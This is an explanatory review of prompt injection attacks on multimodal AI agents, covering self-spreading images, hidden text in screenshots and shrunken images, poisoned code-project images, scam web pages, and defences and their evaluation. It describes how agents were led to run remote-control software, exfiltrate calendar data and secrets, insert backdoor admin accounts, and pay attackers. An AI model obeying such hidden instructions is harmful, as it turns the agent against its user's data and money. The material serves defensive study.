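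Agents may also exchange pictures, which could let an attack spread without further effort from the attacker. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with copies of LLaVA-1.5. Each agent had a chat history and an album of recent pictures. In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and saved the picture in its own album.

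The researchers used the model's weights to optimise a picture for this system. They wanted agents to choose it whenever it was in the album, and to output one harmful sentence both when asking and answering. In the simulation, an agent counted as infected only if it produced that exact sentence.

Let c be the share of agents whose albums contain the picture. Three things determine how this share changes:

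- β is the chance that an asking agent with the picture passes it to a partner without it.
- γ is the chance that an agent with the picture loses it during a round, for example because newer pictures push it out of the album.
- With N agents there are N/2 conversations per round, and the chance that the asking agent has the picture while its partner does not is c(1 − c).

The share in the next round is therefore

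cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)cₜ + βcₜ(1 − cₜ)/2.

If β is greater than 2γ, the share of albums containing the picture settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise, the picture eventually disappears. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, it ends up in 75% of albums, but if γ rises to 0.4, it dies out. A defence could therefore stop the spread without blocking every transfer if it made agents lose the picture quickly enough.

The picture spreads exponentially at first, so reaching a much larger population takes little extra time. If every transfer succeeds and no agent loses the picture, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

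In simulations with 256 agents, the attack began with one agent, and by round 24 about 98% or more were producing the harmful sentence. In a simulation with a million agents, almost all became infected within 27 to 31 rounds. According to the caption of the paper's first figure, this run started from a single agent, but according to the methods section, the researchers put the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing time. By their formula, starting from one agent would add about 14 rounds under ideal conditions.

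Such fast spread depends on the attacker knowing the model and having records of conversations from a similar system. It also depends on the agents meeting at random, saving the pictures they receive and passing them on, and on nobody intervening. Smaller albums slowed the spread. In one setting, 54% of agents were infected at round 16 when albums could hold two pictures, compared with 78% when they could hold ten.

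The attack also worked in a population split equally between LLaVA and InstructBLIP, but the researchers had optimised the picture on both models. Such pictures work poorly on models they were not optimised for, so a population of agents from many developers would probably interrupt its spread.

Readable instructions, whether in a picture or as text, infected no agents in the simulation. This contrasts sharply with the results on the staged websites, but the simulated agents ran on a small model from 2023. More capable models might read and pass on such instructions, in which case attackers would no longer need a picture tailored to each model, but Gu and colleagues did not test this.

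### Why the rates cannot be compared

A reader might conclude from the four benchmarks that websites are more dangerous than phones, or that agents became safer between two papers. The rates cannot support either conclusion, because they measure different things:

| Study | What one test involves | What counts as success | Range of results | Check without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A run from a page with hostile content | Final state or answer matches the attacker's goal | 8–67% | Yes |
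| Cao and colleagues | A full run on a copied site | Language models judge the attack complete | 0–100% | Not in the main results |
| Guo and colleagues | One screenshot | Next action matches the attacker's goal | 23–30% | No |
| Wang and colleagues | One altered point in a record | Click position or answer matches the attacker's goal | 14–88% | Yes |

An attack can fail at more points in a full run than in a test on a single screenshot. If an attack needs five actions and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the attack in 59% of runs. A longer run can also help the attacker, because the agent may see the same message several times. There is therefore no fixed way to convert success rates on single screenshots into success rates for full runs.

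Attempt and completion rates differ just as much. UI-TARS attempted 79% of the shopping attacks but completed 0%, so its result would look alarming in a benchmark that counts attempts and reassuring in one that counts completions.

Without a control, readers also can't tell how many failures the attack caused. Suppose an agent takes the attacker's preferred action on 27% of altered screenshots, but would have taken the same action on 10% of the originals. The attack then accounts for only 17 of the 27 percentage points. Controls also help to distinguish agents that resist from those that lack the ability to comply, as in AgentDojo and *SafeArena*.

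The researchers finalized most of these attacks before testing each model. All the models therefore faced the same content, which makes them easier to compare, but the results don't show how well they would resist an adaptive attack. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they also attacked the checker.

The tests also guarantee that the agent reaches the hostile content. Wu and colleagues start each run on the page that contains it, because an agent that never sees an attack cannot reveal whether it would resist. In ordinary use, the probability of harm is

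P(harm) = P(agent sees the attack) × P(attack succeeds, given that the agent sees it).

Staged tests estimate only the second factor, and only for the tasks, prompts and models they include. None of the four covers the leading models of October 2026. Their rates are most useful for comparing agents within a single benchmark, where each agent receives the same tasks and attacks.

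## Reports from deployed products and the open web

For an attack on the open web to cause harm, someone has to publish hostile content, an agent has to come across it, and the agent then has to do something that costs its user money or data. Most reports about real products and websites cover only part of this chain:

- In a demonstration, a researcher attacks a real product, usually with their own account and data. Success proves that the attack can work on that product as the researcher set it up. It gives no success rate, because the researcher may try many versions and publish the one that works, and it doesn't show that criminals use the attack.
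- In a scan, a company searches websites for hostile instructions. Finding them proves that someone published them, but not that any agent read or obeyed them.
- A confirmed loss proves real harm, provided that the evidence connects the loss to an agent's action and that action to the hostile content.

In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing also broke into other organisations' systems, but no outside attacker was directing them, so those incidents are a separate problem.

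### Claude computer use in 2024

An early demonstration came days after Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer and run typed commands. In *ZombAIs*, a 2024 post on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes trying to take over the computer Claude was operating through a web page. He put a remote-control program on a server, wrote a page that pointed to it, and had Claude visit the page.

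Rehberger's web page got Claude to run a command on the first try. When he tried to make Claude download the program with a typed command, it objected to untrusted addresses. He then rewrote the page as a plain request to download a support tool and start it. Claude clicked the link, searched for the downloaded file, changed its permissions and ran it. Rehberger could then control the computer from his own server. An attacker could use the same access to steal files or install other software.

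Everything on the page was visible, and Claude treated its text as instructions even though it came from the page's author rather than the user. Anthropic had already warned of this risk, and TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable* quotes the company's advice to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions.

Rehberger calls the weakness a fundamental design problem, so Anthropic had no single bug to fix. In a 2025 follow-up, Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix*, he tricked Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a method that criminals already use on people, in which a web page persuades its visitor to run a harmful command. He adds that isolating the computer is not always enough, because an isolated machine may still hold access keys or source code. Both demonstrations used models that are now old, and developers have since published measurements of how well newer ones resist such pages.

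### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

A user who watched Rehberger's page load could have read the instructions. The security company Trail of Bits found a way to hide instructions in a picture until it reaches the model. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) explains that many products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, and that a picture that looks harmless at full size can show readable text once shrunk.

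This works because shrinking combines several pixels into one, and often gives them unequal weights:

new pixel = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where each p is the brightness of an original pixel and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose four dark pixels all have a brightness of 20, and the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The new pixel also has a brightness of 20. If an attacker raises only the first pixel to 120, the new one rises to 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90, while the plain average of the original four is only 45. The change therefore stands out more in the small picture than in the large one. By choosing which pixels to change, an attacker can make letters appear in the small picture that a person would not notice in the original.

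The attacker needs to know how the product shrinks pictures, but does not need the model's weights. Trail of Bits identified each product's shrinking method by submitting test patterns and examining the results. The shrunken picture contains ordinary legible words, so the attack does not depend on an optimised image transferring from one model to another.

In the most detailed demonstration, a user uploaded a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which the researchers had connected to Zapier, a service that links applications. Text hidden in the picture made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. Gemini CLI displayed no preview of the picture. It also did not ask for confirmation, because the Zapier connection approved every tool call automatically.

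Trail of Bits also demonstrated the hidden-text attack on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface, the Gemini API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. In Vertex AI Studio, the user sees the full-size picture while the model receives a scaled-down copy, so even a careful look at the screen would not reveal the hidden text.

The available account of Google's reply is second-hand, from AllMind AI, which publishes automated news summaries. It reports that Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a flaw in the product's default configuration, because the user first has to switch off safeguards. Trail of Bits, however, describes automatic approval as the default for the Zapier connection. Both can be right, since a product may ask for confirmation by default, but a user who follows the instructions for an add-on may turn that protection off without realising it.

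Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product has to shrink a picture, the researchers recommend showing the user the version the model will receive. A preview doesn't help when an agent collects pictures from websites on its own, because the user has no chance to check it. The researchers therefore also recommend requiring the user's explicit approval before text in a picture can start a sensitive tool call.

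### Faint text in Comet's screenshots

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can answer questions about screenshots of web pages. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe hiding instructions on a page in a colour very close to the background. When the user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the hidden text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The researchers could not tell which component extracted the text, because Comet's code is not public.

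The possible harm is large because the assistant acts with the user's logins. The same-origin policy, a browser rule that normally stops one website from reading another's data, doesn't help here because the assistant can open the user's bank or email account just as the user can. Chaikin and Sahib warn that a comment on a discussion site could be enough to make it do so.

They found a related flaw in Fellou, another AI browser, that did not require a screenshot or hidden text. When a user merely asked Fellou to open a site, the browser sent the site's visible text to its model, and that text could override the user's request. The cause is the same as in Comet, which suggests that making faint text easier to notice would solve only part of the problem.

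Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and plans to add similar features. Brave therefore has a reason to publicise its rivals' weaknesses, but this does not make the demonstrations less valid, and the post explains the cause of each clearly enough for others to check.

### Hidden instructions in code projects

Two demonstrations that received press coverage in July 2026 target programmers. Coding agents read the files in a software project, including images, and often have permission to change the code.

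Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes work by the academic ASSET Research Group. The attacker proposes a change to a software project. The change includes an ordinary-looking image and a settings file that tells coding agents to follow the instructions in the image. A human reviewer will probably read the code and skip the image. When an agent later works on an unrelated task, it reads the instructions in the image, opens files that contain secrets such as passwords, and copies the secrets into the project's code in disguised form. Anyone who can read that code and knows how the secrets were disguised can recover them.

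The researchers ran the same model, Claude Sonnet, in several coding tools. It copied the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, it read the same instructions and refused. Claude Code also refused with every other model the researchers tested. Since the model stayed the same, the difference must come from the surrounding software, which controls which files are loaded and what the model reads before it starts. The comparison doesn't show which part of that software mattered, or that Claude Code users are safe from a differently worded attack.

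DeepKeep, a company that sells security for AI systems, developed an attack it calls InkJect. IT-Online reports that the attack affected GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker places an image in a public code project and waits for someone to ask a model to use the project. In one test, a developer wanted a basic information page for a website. The model also added a login system with an administrator account whose details the attacker had chosen, and the developer saw no sign of it. The attacker could use that account to take over the finished site.

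DeepKeep hid the text by making it almost the same colour as its background or by tilting and distorting it. Distortion defeats security tools that transcribe an image with text-recognition software and check the transcript for suspicious wording. The software returns nonsense or nothing, but the vision-language model can still read the words. A developer who adds a transcription step to a newer model may end up checking different text from what the model reads.

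Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports that all four models followed both forms of hidden instruction but would have refused the same instructions as plain text. IT-Online adds that success rates differed between models, but neither article gives the rates or the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell how much more dangerous the image was than the text. DeepKeep also overstates InkJect's novelty by calling it a new class of vulnerability, since Chaikin and Sahib had used nearly invisible text nine months earlier. The distorted text is the more useful finding for filter designers.

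### Replies and fixes

Researchers usually tell the vendor about a weakness before they publish it, so that the vendor has time to repair it. Chaikin and Sahib reported the screenshot flaw to Perplexity 20 days before publishing the details, and the flaw in Fellou 62 days before. What is known about the vendors' replies is limited:

| Demonstration | Product | Vendor's reply | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
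| Embrace The Red, 2024 | Claude computer use | Anthropic had warned of the risk in its documentation | No single flaw to repair |
| Trail of Bits, 2025 | Gemini CLI and other products | Google reportedly said the default configuration was not at fault | None reported |
| Chaikin and Sahib, 2025 | Comet | None reported | None reported |
| Ghostcommit, 2026 | Cursor and Antigravity | None reported | None reported |
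| InkJect, 2026 | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic | None reported, though DeepKeep informed both companies | None reported |

Vendors may have fixed these weaknesses without announcing it. A vendor can retrain a model or change a filter without mentioning the researchers who prompted the change, and an outsider would have to repeat the attack to find out whether it still works.

An announced fix can also be incomplete, as an earlier flaw in Comet shows. Instructions hidden in a Reddit post led the assistant to fetch a one-time password from the user's Gmail account and disclose it. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* reports that Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity in July 2025 and that Perplexity patched the browser within days, but that further tests found the patch incomplete. According to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet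 Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, while Brave could still exploit it weeks later.

A separate security audit by Trail of Bits found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private Gmail data through Comet. Blocking one way of hiding or wording an instruction leaves others available as long as the assistant can read both untrusted pages and private mail in the same session.

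### Searching the web for hostile instructions

Demonstrations don't measure how much hostile content an agent is likely to meet. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for such content in Common Crawl, a public archive of websites that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. It found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

A 32% rise does not show how common the attacks are, because it could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Two measurements are also too few to establish a trend, though growth of 32% every three months would roughly triple the number in a year.

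Most of the effort in finding prompt injection on the web goes into separating attacks from harmless text. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched for known patterns of prompt injection, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. Many matches came from research papers and articles about the subject. An article by Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, shows how a simple search could mistake harmless text for an attack. It opens with an instruction to AI agents, as an attack might, but the instruction is to treat the article's examples as educational and not to follow them.

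Only some of the genuine instructions to agents that Google found are malicious. Others are pranks, helpful guidance, attempts to keep agents away from a site, or attempts to improve a site's position in search results. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that a small number of pages contained instructions meant to make an AI system send out private data, in one case a computer's password file and stored login keys. Google saw few advanced attacks of the kind that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using that research on a large scale.

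Security vendors describe more varied attacks. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42, which drew on data from Palo Alto Networks' own systems, identified 22 ways of constructing hostile instructions and found one page with 24 separate attempts. The attackers' goals ranged from improving search rankings to destroying data and making unauthorised transactions. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* lists ten examples that researchers at Forcepoint's X-Labs found on live sites, with goals such as financial fraud and the theft of access keys. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both sell security products, so they benefit when customers take the threat seriously. Collections of notable examples also can't show how common such pages are, because they aren't random samples.

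These searches mainly concern hidden text rather than images. The people who wrote the hostile pages hid words in the code or styled them so that visitors could not see them. Google examined the text that Common Crawl extracts from each page, which omits words inside pictures. It also left social media, where people share many pictures, for a separate study. The searches therefore provide almost no evidence about how many hostile images are online.

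Finding those images would be harder than finding text. A scanner would have to download each picture, read it with text-recognition software or a vision-language model, and repeat this at the different sizes to which products might shrink it. Ordinary text recognition would miss DeepKeep's distorted text, so the count would still be too low.

### Four models that paid

Zscaler, another company that sells security products, studied two hostile sites more closely, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes both. The first, which Zscaler calls a payment scam, looked like documentation for a Python software library. It instructed any agent working on a coding task to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The second copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained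 hidden text that told agents to treat the copy as the authoritative version and rank it first.

Zscaler then built its own agent that could browse and make cryptocurrency payments, and ran it in an isolated environment with each of 26 language models. Four of the models made the fraudulent payment. Rescana names Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that were susceptible in controlled tests. All of these except Llama 3.3 70B can process images, but the hostile instructions were text.

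Zscaler's test is closer to real conditions than a benchmark with invented attacks, because criminals wrote the page and Zscaler supplied only the agent. Four of the 26 models (about 15%) paid, but this figure doesn't show what share of visits by agents would end in payment, because some models have more users than others and many agents have no means of payment. Zscaler also told its agent to help developers with coding problems, a task that suited the scam.

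The result cannot be combined with Google's scan to estimate how many people lose money, because the scan counts pages without weighting them by how often agents visit. One hostile page with many visitors could do more harm than thousands that nobody opens.

### Whether anyone has lost money

Some accounts present Zscaler's findings as confirmed thefts. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an incident database, says the two campaigns caused financial losses. The entry notes that its summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views. Rescana also describes cryptocurrency payments to attackers as confirmed.

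The evidence from the attacker's wallet does not show that hidden text caused an AI agent to pay. SC Media reports that the wallet had received some payments, but none for the 0.0012 ether that the site requested. The payments could have come from another scam, from the attacker's own accounts, or from people, since Infosecurity Magazine notes that the same site tried to deceive human developers. A payment of the requested amount would have been better evidence, but an investigator would still have needed the agent's log to confirm that the agent paid because of the hidden text.

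Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attackers may have asked for small amounts deliberately, to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, some victims might never notice losing a few dollars, which is a plausible reason for losses to go unreported but not evidence that any occurred.

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money or data to an attack delivered through an image. The calendar data in Trail of Bits' demonstration and the administrator account in DeepKeep's came from tests. Attackers may not use images much yet, since hidden web text is easier to write and already works on some agents.

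Victims and investigators might also fail to recognise such an attack. A website owner who found an unexpected administrator account would probably suspect a stolen password or a careless programmer before a picture in the project's files. To trace the account to the picture, an investigator would need a record of the agent's actions and a copy of the image as the model received it. If the product had saved only the full-size original, instructions that become readable only when the image is shrunk would not be visible in the saved file.

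## Trials of defences for agents

Role markers label each part of an agent's input and are meant to stop the agent from following instructions in a web page. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models instead rely heavily on how a passage sounds.

### Why models mistake a page for the user

Ye and colleagues placed identical copies of ordinary web text inside the labels for each role, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations which label surrounded a copy. Because the text was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then ran it on real user messages labelled as tool output. On four open models, it still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88% and the tool role no more than 20%.

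They also built an attack on this weakness by adding a passage to each harmful request. The passage imitated the target model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models almost always refused such requests on their own, but complied about 60% of the time when the passage was added. Absurd reasons worked nearly as well as plausible ones. When another model reworded the passages to remove the style but keep the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

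The fall from 61% to 10% comes from a jailbreak, in which the user sends the forged reasoning. Users have no single writing style to remove, so the researchers tested prompt injection differently. They hid a command in web pages telling the agent to upload a secrets file, and varied the text around the command in 212 ways. Some versions claimed that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. The surrounding texts may have differed in other persuasive ways, although the relation held after the researchers controlled for the role each text claimed. All these experiments used text, so they do not show how models assign a role to words in a screenshot.

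A model can resist malicious instructions in a page either by recognising that pages have no authority to give them or by recognising a familiar attack. The second method fails when an attacker finds new wording. Ye and colleagues report in an extended account of the work that the leading commercial models now mostly withstand forged reasoning. The researchers think these models have learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, including the models' own, rather than to identify where the text came from.

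### Warnings and detectors

Developers can defend an agent in four broad ways. They can warn the model in its prompt, add a detector that stops the run, change the model or the form of its input, or limit what the agent can do once it has read hostile content.

A warning is easy to add, but it relies on the model that the attacker is trying to deceive. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two warnings on Qwen2-VL-7B, using pictures with an injected instruction printed beside the original image. Without a defence, the model carried out the injected instruction correctly in 25.1% of cases. A general warning about prompt injection reduced this to 10.7%, but accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 49.6% to 42.7%. The second warning, a direct order to ignore instructions in the image, raised the attack's success rate to 31.5%. In a similar test with speech and another model, both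 warnings more than doubled the success rate. The researchers suspect that a warning can draw the model's attention to the injected instruction.

In-context defence is a longer form of warning that gives the model a few worked examples of how to reason about a suspicious page.

Detectors are programs separate from the agent. WARD, a small vision-language model, classifies a page as harmful or harmless from the user's task, the screenshot and the page's HTML. SnapGuard measures visual features of the screenshot and checks for phrases that call for action. DeAction checks the agent's next action instead of the page, and blocks actions that do not fit the user's task. The main drawback of all three is false alarms, which interrupt legitimate work.

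### Explicit pop-ups and disguised ones

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared these defences on two agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The browser agent received a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while the computer agent received only the screenshot.

The trials started with the pop-ups from VPI-Bench, which appear on copied websites and openly state the attacker's demands. The undefended browser agent attempted the attack in 98.8% of 171 runs and completed it in 35.1%. Much of this gap reflects the agent's limited skill. It completed 59 of the 63 attacks that only required uploading a file, but one of the 108 that also required deleting or editing one.

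Prompt warnings barely helped. With these warnings, the browser agent still attempted 97% to 98% of the attacks and completed 35% to 38%. SnapGuard, DeAction and two sizes of WARD each reduced both figures to zero.

Without a defence, the computer agent's first click landed inside the pop-up, other than on the close button, on 71.8% of 234 pages. The same four defences cut this share to between 0% and 7.3%. DeAction's 7.3% corresponds to 17 pages, and on all of them the agent clicked a download button that would have fetched the attacker's file. Only 52 pages had such a button, so DeAction failed on about a third of them, a serious weakness against this kind of attack despite its low overall rate.

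The detectors' seemingly excellent results are on VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which are easy to recognise because their text states what the attacker wants. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues therefore built another benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, with 180 pages for each agent. Its pop-ups look like routine security checks, sign-in prompts or permission requests. Each has a button that leads to a fake sign-in form, a permission page or a download, but the destination appears only in the HTML, not in a screenshot. The researchers counted an agent as compromised if it typed something into the form, granted the permission or requested the file.

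The researchers tested each defence first on fixed pages and then under adaptive attack, in which a language model received a description of the defence and revised the pop-up's wording and appearance in response to feedback. The model had up to ten tries per page, and the researchers then ran the chosen version three more times. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent was compromised.

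| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Computer agent, fixed | Computer agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| Warning from VPI-Bench | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| In-context defence | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

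WARD stopped every explicit pop-up in the browser runs but almost none of the disguised ones, even before the attacker adapted. Across all the defences tested, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on both agents.

Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed pages came from a check on visual complexity, which plain areas of the pages happened to trigger, so its good results owed little to recognising attacks. Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker could change the pages' appearance. DeAction's alarms were better justified, since a browser extension or a notification has nothing to do with finding a cheap hotel. It worked best against permission pages and less well against sign-in forms, because signing in is a plausible step in many tasks.

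In a test with clean pages and ordinary cookie banners, DeAction also interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs by the browser agent and 5 of 60 by the computer agent. The other detectors raised no false alarms in this test.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned WARD on their attack pages to see whether training would help. It then stopped every attack but also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for the browser agent and 38.9% for the computer agent, up from 1.1% before. Because WARD had trained on these attack pages, its perfect score does not show how it would perform on new ones.

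A real sign-in prompt and a fake one can look identical in a screenshot, and a detector that uses only the screenshot then cannot block the fake without also blocking the real one. The two differ in where their buttons lead, but none of the tested defences restricted the sites where an agent could enter a password or download a file. Such a restriction would not depend on the pop-up's wording.

The rates come from a small open model and are not estimates for the leading commercial agents. Any typed text also counted as a compromise, whether or not it was a real password. Ten tries is a small number, though, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

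Attack pages that had succeeded against Qwen also compromised agents built on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 84% to 95% of runs on average, with no further changes, whereas optimised images rarely transfer this well. An attacker could therefore develop a page against a freely available agent and use it on another with the same defence.

### Steering the model away from an injection

ARGUS, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, works inside the model. They trained classifiers on its activations to tell whether it was following the user's instruction or an injected one. If a is the vector of activations in one layer, and w and b are the classifier's weights and offset, then a positive score w·a + b means that the model is following the injection. The method replaces a with a − αw, where

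α = max(0, (w·a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²).

This moves the score to −τ, a value typical of a model that is following its user. For example, if τ is 3, the method lowers a score of 2 by 5, to −3, but leaves the activations unchanged if the score is already −4. This limits how much the method degrades ordinary answers. ARGUS uses a fixed strength for the first token and adjusts it for the rest.

ARGUS steers the model only if another classifier detects an injection. A final check replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker. On pictures, ARGUS reduced attack success from 25.1% to 0.1% and added about three milliseconds per answer. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 49.6%. Retraining the model to prefer the user's instruction left attack success at 2.3% and lowered clean accuracy to 40.7%, so it was less successful here than abstention training had been on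 documents with covered answers.

The result is promising, but the tests were narrow. Every test picture contained the same kind of injection, which told the model to ignore other instructions and print some random text. The tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the defence, or a disguised pop-up that seems to help with the user's task. The method also requires changing the model's activations, which a company that rents a commercial model cannot do.

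### Turning untrusted text into pictures

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes Pictionary, a defence that leaves the model unchanged. When an agent retrieves an email, web page or document as text, Pictionary converts it into a picture of the same words. The user's request remains text.

This defence relies on models favouring written instructions over instructions in pictures, though attackers use both. When the researchers gave six models two conflicting, harmless instructions, one as text and one in a picture, the models followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often. They could read the picture and usually obeyed it when it contained the only instruction. The researchers attribute the difference to training, which mostly teaches models to follow written instructions and to describe pictures.

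The InkJect demonstration reportedly found that models followed instructions in pictures that they would have refused as text. Both results can be true, because InkJect used harmful instructions. Models may be less inclined to obey instructions in a picture but also worse at refusing harmful content in one.

Pictionary also faced adaptive attacks. The researchers pooled the texts found by two automated methods and by seven human experts who spent 144 hours on the task. They tried every text on every model and counted a case as compromised if any of them worked. These are the results for banking tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated test environment:

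| Model | Compromised, untrusted content as text | Compromised, untrusted content as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The benefit depends almost entirely on the model. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with a set of 42 cases, in which each model improved by only one case.

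Task success fell by only about one to two percentage points in simulated customer service. In a software repair test, it did not change for Kimi-K2.6 but fell by 9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for GPT-5.4 mini, because one misread character can spoil a code edit. Pictures also cost more to process than text, though the total cost at most doubled.

Pictionary does not protect an agent that works from screenshots, because the untrusted content it reads is already a picture. Training agents to operate screens might also remove the effect the defence relies on. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three open models to follow harmless instructions in pictures, attacks delivered as pictures became 13 to 19 percentage points more successful.

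### Planning before the agent reads anything

Some system designs assume that hostile content will deceive a model and try to limit what happens next. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend it, describes a division of work that runs roughly as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted content. It writes a short program of tool calls.
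2. A separate model reads emails or web pages and extracts values for the program, such as a date or an address. It cannot give instructions to the planner.
3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to each value so that it can track how the program uses it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email. Hostile text in that email cannot add a step that deletes the mailbox, because the program has no such step, but it could still supply the wrong address. A policy can catch this, for instance by requiring the user's approval before the program sends a file to an address taken from an email.

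Computer use is harder to plan in advance, because an agent normally looks at the screen before it chooses each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write a program with branches for situations that might arise, such as closing a cookie notice if one is visible. A separate vision-language model looks at the screen, makes these checks and supplies the coordinates for clicks. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for tasks in AgentDojo.

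The paper reports that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence, 62 (57%) had at least one working plan when five were tried for each task. With a single plan per task, only 31 (28.4%) succeeded. A user would need a way to recognise the successful plan, and failed attempts might already have changed files or sent messages.

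The claimed improvement of up to 19% for a smaller model has the same problem. UI-TARS completed 24.4% of all tasks without the defence and 29.0% with the best of three plans. With one plan, the same scoring gives about 22.0%, slightly lower than without the defence. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

In return, a hostile page cannot insert a new action into the plan, but it can still affect which of the planned actions the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this weakness branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing cookie notices. CaMeL's policies can check the recipient of an email, but they offer little help with clicks, because a click is only a pair of coordinates and its effect depends on what is on the screen. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code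 and asking a second model to check each click, but some attacks got past both.

The disguised pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI would be a useful test of this design. A plan to find the cheapest television shouldn't need to include typing a password, so the agent should not enter one in a fake sign-in form. The risk would be greater in a task that requires signing in.

### Permissions and confirmation

Developers can apply the same principle more simply by limiting what an agent can access or spend. An agent that compares hotel prices does not need access to the user's email, and a shopping agent can have a spending limit. These restrictions work even when an attacker has completely deceived the model. They also make the agent less useful, because a user who wants it to book the hotel has to grant it more access.

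User confirmation is a compromise between giving an agent full access and giving it none. The agent works freely but asks the user before it sends a message, makes a payment or downloads a file. This protects only users who read the request and can see what the action will do. Automatic approval, as in Trail of Bits' calendar demonstration, removes that protection. For a pop-up like those in AdaptiveVPI, the confirmation would have to show where the button really leads, because its label looks harmless.

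Foerster and colleagues point out that users could approve a complete plan before it runs. But the researchers' plans average 213 lines of code, so most users would need a reliable summary.

### One attempt and a hundred

Developers appear to be making progress against injections. According to Ye and colleagues, the leading laboratories now test their models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, mainly with attacks that adapt or repeat. They also cite a May 2026 paper in which automated attacks still succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4.

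Independent tests by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues show how much the attacker's effort matters. Fixed attacks delivered as text in AgentDojo succeeded 0.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.8% against GPT-5.5. When success with any text from the adaptive pool counted, the rates were 14.3% and 19.0%. The comparison is approximate because the adaptive figures cover only banking tasks, but the fixed results alone would make the problem look almost solved.

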